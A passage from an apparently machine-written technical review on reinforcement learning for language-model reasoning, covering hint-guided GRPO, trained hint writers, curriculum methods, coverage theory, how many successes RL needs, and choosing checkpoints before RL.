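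The team took 5,586 of the harder training problems in MATH and kept the 595 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed to solve in 64 attempts. For each one, they showed the model the first 20% of the reference solution and sampled eight answers. If none was right, they showed 40%, and so on up to the whole solution. They kept the shortest prefix that produced a correct answer, then trained the model on each problem both with and without that prefix.

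Prefixes raised the average reward on hard MATH problems from 0.091 with no prefix to 0.790 with the full solution. The 0.091 average is far above the model's 0.7% success rate on the 595 problems, so it presumably comes from a broader set of problems.

Qu and colleagues trained in a similar way, with equal numbers of guided and unguided problems, and relied on the skill carrying over from the guided ones. They found that the model gradually learned to solve the unguided versions too. This is plausible if the model's answers with and without the prefix have much in common, because an update that improves one set then improves the other. But the answers may have little in common, as the shortcut example shows.

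Agrawal's team tries to correct the mismatch with importance weights. When the model writes a token after seeing the hint, the update multiplies that token's contribution by

(probability of the token without the hint) / (probability of the token with the hint).

If the hint raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the token counts for a third as much. An answer that copies the hint therefore gets little credit, while one that the model might have written without the hint keeps most of its credit.

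For whole answers, Agrawal and colleagues prove that such weights make the expected update equal to the one for the problem without a hint. This is the right target, but it means that hints cannot make the average update larger. If the success rate is p without the hint and q with it, the weights on right answers average p/q. When p is 0.1% and q is 50%, right answers keep only 0.2% of their credit. Hints still make the estimate less noisy, because many small contributions replace a few large ones. The actual algorithm weights tokens one at a time and clips the weights, so it follows this result only roughly.

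The results fit this concern. The table shows single-attempt accuracy, first averaged over three sets of competition and exam problems, then on the hard training problems. The middle row is the team's own version of the Qu recipe.

| Training | Tests, 7B model | Tests, 3B model | Tests, 1.5B model | Hard training problems, 7B | Hard training problems, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 27.8% | 23.5% | 17.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
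| Prefixes, no correction | 30.3% | 24.0% | 17.9% | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| Prefixes with correction | 31.7% | 25.2% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 1.3% |

The corrected method did best on the tests at all three sizes. Two other uncorrected methods fell below plain GRPO on the 3B and 1.5B models. The team takes this as a sign that the mismatch harms small models more, but it trained each of these models only once per method. On the problems that the hints were meant to unlock, the corrected 3B model hardly improved, so its better test scores must have come mostly from something else. Even the best 7B model solved only about 15% of these problems at least once in 16 attempts.

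Dropping the hint from the update without applying any weights is worse than leaving it in. In one of the team's runs, this caused the reward to collapse. Liao and colleagues saw a milder effect on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where average accuracy was 56.5% when the update ignored the hint and 59.2% when it included it. They therefore keep the hint in the update and use it less as the model improves.

### Hints from the model itself

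A hint can be a plan instead of the beginning of a solution. In the method of Liao and colleagues, the model reads the reference solution and writes a short plan that leaves out the calculations. It gets this plan only if all its answers to the problem alone were wrong, and it gets a more detailed plan if the first one doesn't help.

The best hint makes the model succeed about half the time, because groups with both right and wrong answers are then most common. A hint that suits an early checkpoint will be too strong for a later one, so the model has to keep writing new hints. On 4,500 very hard problems, hints written during training worked better than hints written beforehand, even when the model rotated through ten of the earlier hints per problem.

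Self-written hints brought some unused problems into training. With ordinary GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never produced a right answer to 40.2% of its training problems, and with hints this fell to 30.0%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share fell from 1.3% to 1.0%, yet its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was still 1.3 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. Reaching new problems is unlikely to explain all of that gain. Hints also give the model more successes on problems it would otherwise solve only occasionally.

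### A second model trained to give hints

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate model to write the hints. It reads the problem, one of the solver's failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver attempts the problem eight times with each hint. A hint gets a high reward if these attempts produce a mixture of right and wrong answers and the right answers do not depend too much on the hint.

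The team measures that dependence, which it calls hint reliance, as

ρ = log π(answer | problem and hint) − log π(answer | problem),

averaged over the right answers. If q is the success rate with the hint and p the rate without it, then

p ≥ q e^(−ρ).

The proof bounds the average of e^(−ρ) over right answers written with the hint. This average is at most p/q and, by Jensen's inequality, at least e raised to minus the average ρ. If a hint gives 50% success with a reliance of 2.3, the model must already succeed at least 5% of the time without it.

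The inequality applies to the current model and does not predict how much training will help. It also implies that if the model almost never solves a problem, any effective hint for that problem must have high reliance. If p is 0.1% and q is 50%, ρ must be at least 6.2. Preferring hints with low reliance therefore steers training toward problems the model can nearly solve already. In practice the team divides ρ by the length of the answer, which makes the penalty much milder, but the guarantee no longer holds.

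The penalty changed the style of the hints. For a problem about the path of a moving intersection point, the hint writer trained without the penalty set up coordinates and equations in 108 words, and the solver then succeeded 38% of the time. The one trained with the penalty wrote 18 words, suggesting only that the solver introduce a parameter and eliminate it, and the success rate was 13%. But short hints can still reveal too much. Another, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, said the result was "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25, so the hint gave almost all of it away, although the method is supposed to reject such hints.

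Both teams trained on the same 15,000 problems, so their results are roughly comparable. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Source of the hints | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Training time on Qwen, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 21.9% | 41.1% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 41.0% | 1.5 |
| The model itself | 23.9% | 42.3% | 2.3 |
| A trained hint writer | 24.6% | 44.2% | 2.6 |

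Hints from GPT-5.2, by far the strongest model here, did not help. Liao and colleagues think the hints may have revealed too much. Removing the reliance penalty lowered the trained hint writer's results by about a point, to 23.7% and 42.7%. The better methods also took more than twice as long per run, and both teams reported whichever of several checkpoints had the best test scores. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain with equal computation.

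### Twenty worked solutions per round

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a little supervised training, rather than hints during RL, to produce the first successes. They sample up to 256 answers to each training problem and record which attempt is the first to succeed. A teacher then writes solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it does not solve in 256. The model trains briefly on these solutions by SFT and then on a wider range of problems by GRPO. The team then measures problem difficulty again and repeats the process, for three rounds in all.

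The range of problem difficulty depends on how much the model can already solve. If the model still can't solve most problems, the team mixes in easier ones so that some attempts earn a reward. The team drops the easy ones as the model improves.

Across five models and three tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 problems that the starting models could solve.

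The gains were uneven, and ordinary RL beat the curriculum for Qwen3-8B on two of the three tests, scoring 46.2% against 34.4% on MATH500 with one attempt per problem. Each year's AIME test set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. With one attempt per problem, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers solved 15.2% of MATH500, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If a token limit or an unsuitable answer format held that model back, part of its improvement came from removing the obstacle and not from learning new mathematics.

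## How much signal is enough: the cases compared

RL has started from success rates as high as one in four and from models that never succeeded in thousands of attempts.

| Case | Starting signal | Source of the successes | Result of RL | How failure showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 50 bits | correct chain in 25% of samples | worked solutions in pre-training | greedy accuracy from 50% to 100% | longer answers, still at chance |
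| Multiplication | up to 25% of samples right, greedy accuracy near 0% | worked examples | greedy accuracy near 100% | 7-digit reward stayed near zero |
| Grade-school problems, Llama 3B | a few right answers, mostly without working | fewer than 200 worked solutions in SFT | matched, then passed, SFT on full working | answers stayed short and accuracy low |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 15.6% on AIME 2024 | very broad pre-training | 77.9% | smaller models wrote longer, repetitive answers |
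| Countdown, Llama 3B | low accuracy, little backtracking | brief training on solutions that check and retry | about 60% | levelled off near 30% |
| Password-locked models | occasional good answers | imitation of a weaker model | most of the hidden skill on code | no recovery from random tokens |
| 1B model after 4 billion tokens | about 2% on GSM8K | mathematics in pre-training | about 18%, best of four seeds | validation reward near 0.1, from format points |
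| Synthetic arithmetic | some successes in 128 samples | pre-training on shorter problems | up to 42 points more pass@128 | reward levelled off on the longest problems |
| Equations with 0-or-1 answers | about 50%, by guessing | easier equations | 92–99% | accuracy stayed near 50% |
| Ten-branch star graphs | none | five-branch graphs | hard graphs solved | reward of 0, or about 0.5 with unhelpful easy graphs |
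| Manufactoria | none in 128 samples per puzzle | partial credit | whole puzzle family solved | reward of 0, or partial credit that levelled off |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen 1.7B | none in 64 samples per problem | parts of a teacher's solution | AIME pass@256 from 57.8% to 70.0% | little progress after step 400 without hints |

No single success rate separates the runs that worked from those that failed. The parity models of Tsilivis and colleagues and the language models trained only on the hardest equations both started with a reward of 50–60%. Only the parity models learned, because a quarter of their answers came from a method that works, while the language models got nearly all their reward by guessing.

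Training can also fail with a reward above zero. Prakash and Buvanesh got a reward of 0.5 with unhelpful easy graphs, which on its own could be mistaken for a sign that the model was halfway to solving the task.

### Coverage as a cost

Theorists have tried to express the base model's contribution as one number. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, consider the policy π* that earns the most reward after a KL penalty of strength β. Their coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which π* raises the probability of any answer:

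C = max π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

If π* gives an answer 50% of the time and the base model gives it 0.1% of the time, the factor is 500. C is roughly the number of answers one must sample from the base model to get a good one by chance, so a small C means good coverage.

Their main theorem is a lower bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and enough adjustable parameters, there are problems on which any algorithm must draw at least on the order of

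min(C, e^(1/(2β)))

samples, unless it checks a sizeable share of all possible answers. The exponential term is there because a strong KL penalty keeps π* close to the base model, which limits how large C can get.

The proof uses a single problem with one good answer, which the base model almost never writes. An algorithm can sample from the base model until the answer turns up, which takes about C samples. Or it can search for parameter settings that make the answer common, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Because the proof uses only one problem, it does not apply to training sets in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones.

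Coverage has to affect how many answers an algorithm draws, but not how many it checks. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many pairs of answers but checks a pair only if it differs enough from those already checked. It uses the results to estimate the reward of other answers. The number of checks does not grow with C, although the number of samples does. This would help most where checking takes a lot of time or computation, as in formal verification.

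Under a further assumption about π*, exploring token by token also reduces the amount of sampling needed. Suppose a good answer has ten tokens and π* makes each one twice as likely as the base model does. The factor for the whole answer is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but for each token it is only 2. All these results are for a simplified model with fixed features, similar to a language model in which only the last layer can change.

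For right-or-wrong rewards, coverage has a simpler form. Take a policy that keeps the base model's right answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. If the base model succeeds with probability p, each right answer becomes 1/p times as likely. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that no policy with the maximum reward has a smaller average factor than

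E[1/p(x)],

where the average is over problems x. Two problems with success rates of 50% and 0.1% have an average accuracy of 25%, but their average 1/p is 501, and nearly all of it comes from the harder one. Average accuracy can therefore look healthy while part of the training set is out of reach.

### Why a lower prediction loss can mean worse coverage

Pre-training minimizes prediction loss, and lower loss does not always mean better coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile for a model π̂ relative to a distribution π of answers:

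Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N], with y drawn from π.

Cov_N is the share of answers from a policy π that the model is at least N times less likely to give than π is, so lower is better. If π solves the task and we keep the best of about N answers drawn from the model, the success rate falls short of π's by an amount of the same order as Cov_N.

Prediction loss depends on the average of log(π/π̂), which is the KL divergence, whereas Cov_N depends on how often log(π/π̂) is large, so the two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A matches the data on 99% of answers but makes the other 1% too rare by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, a factor of e for each of a thousand tokens. Model B makes every answer 20 times too rare and puts the rest of its probability on nonsense. The KL divergence is about 10 for A and 3 for B, so B has the lower loss. At N = 10, however, A covers 99% of answers and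 B covers none. At N = 100, B covers all of them and A still misses 1%, so which model is the better starting point also depends on how many samples one can draw.

A general inequality does connect the two measures:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1).

This bound is often too weak to use. An excess loss of 0.01 per token adds up to a KL divergence of 10 over 1,000 tokens. At N = 1,000, the right-hand side is then 1.7, which does not limit the share because a share cannot exceed 1 anyway.

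Next-token prediction nevertheless tends to produce good coverage. If a model gives a training answer at most 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that answer is at least ln N below that of the true distribution, so the best-fitting model cannot do this often. Chen and colleagues use this argument to bound Cov_N at about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, for a family of models with d parameters and n training examples. The KL divergence, by contrast, can grow in proportion to the length of the answers.

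The difference can be very large when an answer is rare. If one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the data, there is a 61% chance that 500 training examples will include none of it. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives that kind of answer zero probability. This makes the KL divergence infinite, even though the model still covers 99.9% of the data.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@N better when N was large. The main theorem assumes that the model family can represent the data exactly. Coverage compares whole texts, so it can underrate a model that reaches the right answer in different words. The data must also contain good answers. Chen and colleagues add that the minimum requirement for RL itself is still unknown.

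### About 35 successful groups

Two studies from November 2026 addressed that question using small models and artificial tasks. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In one puzzle, a player must open a chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works four times in five, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only the hammer works, so after the key fails twice, the hammer is the better choice.

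The team varied how often the training games showed a player switching tools at that point, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000, and then ran GRPO. The results were close to all or nothing. In 138 of the 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of nine kinds of obstacle. In 53 it learned to switch for all nine, and in only 19 for some of them. When the games showed the switch in at most one decision in 232, all 90 runs failed. RL even cut the small probability the model had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

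The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches at the right time and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability qᵢ on problem i, each group has N attempts, and the run visits every problem r times, this number is

D = Σᵢ r(1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N).

The team calculated D from the base model before training. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% at a D of about 10, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80.

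Counting single attempts worked less well. With a budget of 102,400 attempts and the most frequent switch, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4, but only one of ten with groups of 256. With groups of 256, the budget covers only 400 problems, about 20 of which would have a changed lock, so a run cannot reach 35 successful groups without repeating problems. When the team showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs succeeded.

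More training also made the rarer switch learnable. At one decision in 232, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with budgets four and eight times as large, close to the 15.1 that the formula had predicted. One long run succeeded for nine of ten seeds, while eight separate short runs with the same total budget succeeded at least once for only three of ten. Chance near such a threshold might also explain why some seeds failed and others succeeded from the same early pre-training checkpoints.

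The figure of 35 successful groups comes only from this puzzle world. The models had at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and had to learn only one kind of decision. Even there, a lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed. The team also tried a real language model, OLMo-3-7B, but it could not play whole games reliably enough for RL. On Manufactoria, a success rate of one in 10,000 programs would have produced about 35 successful groups during the 450 steps before the jump. The real rate started lower and rose over those steps, so the match with the puzzle figure may be a coincidence.

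### Knowing the steps without finding the solution

The other study, by Qu, used two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string to the left, and the other adds three to its first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both kinds. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned each operation separately and performed both almost perfectly. Before RL, none of them solved any of the 150 test problems, even with 64 samples per problem.

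RL left the two Qwen models at zero. After SFT on 100 worked combinations, they solved about 5–6% of problems in one attempt. RL then raised this to 45% for one model and 31% for the other.

The third model, Gemma-3-1B, improved from zero to 48% without any worked combinations. Qu found in its logs that before RL it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples per problem. If each of the six was solved only once, that is about one success in 21,000 samples. At that rate, there is a 64% chance that all 9,600 test samples would fail, so the model could easily score zero on the test despite having an ability that RL could use.

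Testing the steps separately could also mislead. Qu measures a model's component skills by posing each step alone and taking the accuracy on the weakest one. Some checkpoints almost always failed the second operation on its own, yet used it correctly in a few complete solutions, and RL then raised their pass@1 to 17–40%. Qu therefore does not claim that component skills predict more than full solutions do. Measuring component skills may still help in choosing a remedy, since a model that can perform the steps but not combine them needs practice combining them, while a model that lacks a step needs to learn it first. Two operations on short strings are a narrow test of this idea, because most real problems can be divided into steps in more than one way.

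### What zero successes proves

As Gemma's unseen successes show, a score of zero does not rule out a small success rate. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is about 3/n, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The last column of the table applies each limit to a training step with 768 rollouts, the number Sun and colleagues used on Manufactoria.

| Samples, all failures | Success rate still possible | Steps that would contain a success |
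|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | practically all |
| 12,800 | 0.023% | 16%, or about one in six |
| 128,000 | 0.0023% | 1.8%, or one in 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.2%, or one in 435 |

Even after 128 failures on a single puzzle, the success rate could be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, 31% of groups of 16 would contain a success, which is plenty for GRPO. Sun and colleagues tested 100 puzzles and had 12,800 failures in all, which lowers the limit on the average success rate to 0.023%. A run at that limit would still produce a success about once every six steps. Plain GRPO produced none on these puzzles, which suggests that the true rate was lower. A hundred steps without a reward add 76,800 failures, enough to lower the limit to about 0.004%.

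A weakness of pooling is that the limit applies to the average over the puzzles in the test. Suppose the model could solve 2% of the training puzzles, each with a success rate of 5%. The average rate would be 0.1%, four times the pooled limit, but a random test set of 100 puzzles would have a 13% chance of containing none of the solvable ones. Testing more puzzles a few times each guards against this better than testing the same ones more often.

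Whether a model's success rate is zero also depends on the prompt. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 50 star graphs with 25 branches, given 16 attempts at each. A model that picked branches at random and copied them correctly would have solved about 24 of them. The paper attributes the failure to the model concentrating on a wrong branch, and its remedy is to search for a better prompt.

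Instructions and length limits can also change pass@k at large k. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter base model's pass@256 rose from 51.2% to 54.4% with added instructions on how to approach a problem, but a 4-billion-parameter model's fell from 63.3% to 55.8%. Before RL, more than a fifth of the larger model's answers ran past the length limit. Developers who want to predict the results of an RL run should therefore test the base model with the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit as the run.

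### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers mostly have to arrange such tests themselves. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 RL software frameworks and listed no mechanism in any of them for managing the choice of base model.

A checkpoint with a lower score after SFT can be the better starting point for RL, so the usual shortcut of picking the highest scorer can fail. Suppose one checkpoint always solves half the training problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, 50% against 30%, but the samples in each of its groups are either all correct or all wrong, so GRPO learns nothing. For the second, 99.7% of groups of 16 contain both successes and failures. Pass@64 ranks the two correctly, with 50% for the first and practically 100% for the second.

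Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found real cases of this kind among hundreds of models. Eight passes through the same SFT data gave a better score before RL than two passes did, but a visibly worse model afterward. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly, perhaps because those solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but led to weaker results after RL. The table shows how well three measures taken before RL predicted the models' ranking by accuracy after RL, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

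| Checkpoints compared | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, same SFT dataset | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, same SFT dataset | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B, different SFT data | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, different SFT data | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is the prediction loss on worked solutions that the model did not train on. It rises when a model starts to memorize its SFT data, even while test scores are still improving. It can be used to compare checkpoints only if they were trained on the same kind of data. Otherwise, a checkpoint may have a higher loss just because the held-out solutions are in an unfamiliar style. Kang and colleagues suggest first discarding checkpoints with both low accuracy and high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. To predict the actual score after RL, developers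 also need a few complete RL runs for calibration.

These correlations come only from mathematics and GRPO. The team left its Qwen3 models out of the comparison because they all ended at nearly the same accuracy, whatever SFT they had received. Pass@64 also requires at least 64 answers per problem, which takes a lot of compute when answers are long.

Chen and colleagues propose a test that takes less compute and doesn't require generating new answers. It compares every pair of checkpoints and counts, for each one, the held-out solutions to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. It then selects the checkpoint whose highest count across all its comparisons is lowest. On their graph task, this method chose better checkpoints for pass@N than selecting the lowest KL divergence did.

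Either too little or too much SFT can ruin an RL run. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run Python code while it reasons, then started RL after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the SFT data. The run that started after 8 passes worked, but the other two collapsed. After one pass, the model called the tool often but had not learned to use it well. After 16, its pass@1 was higher than after 8, so the usual shortcut of choosing the checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have led to a failed run.

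The late failure had little to do with a shortage of successes. RL systems often use one program to generate answers and another to compute updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch was about five times larger after 16 passes than after 8. The team attributes the increase to overfitting the teacher's answers. Cheng and colleagues choose checkpoints by pass@k and answer length, but neither measures the mismatch directly. Comparing the two programs' probabilities on a small batch of answers before a long run would detect it.
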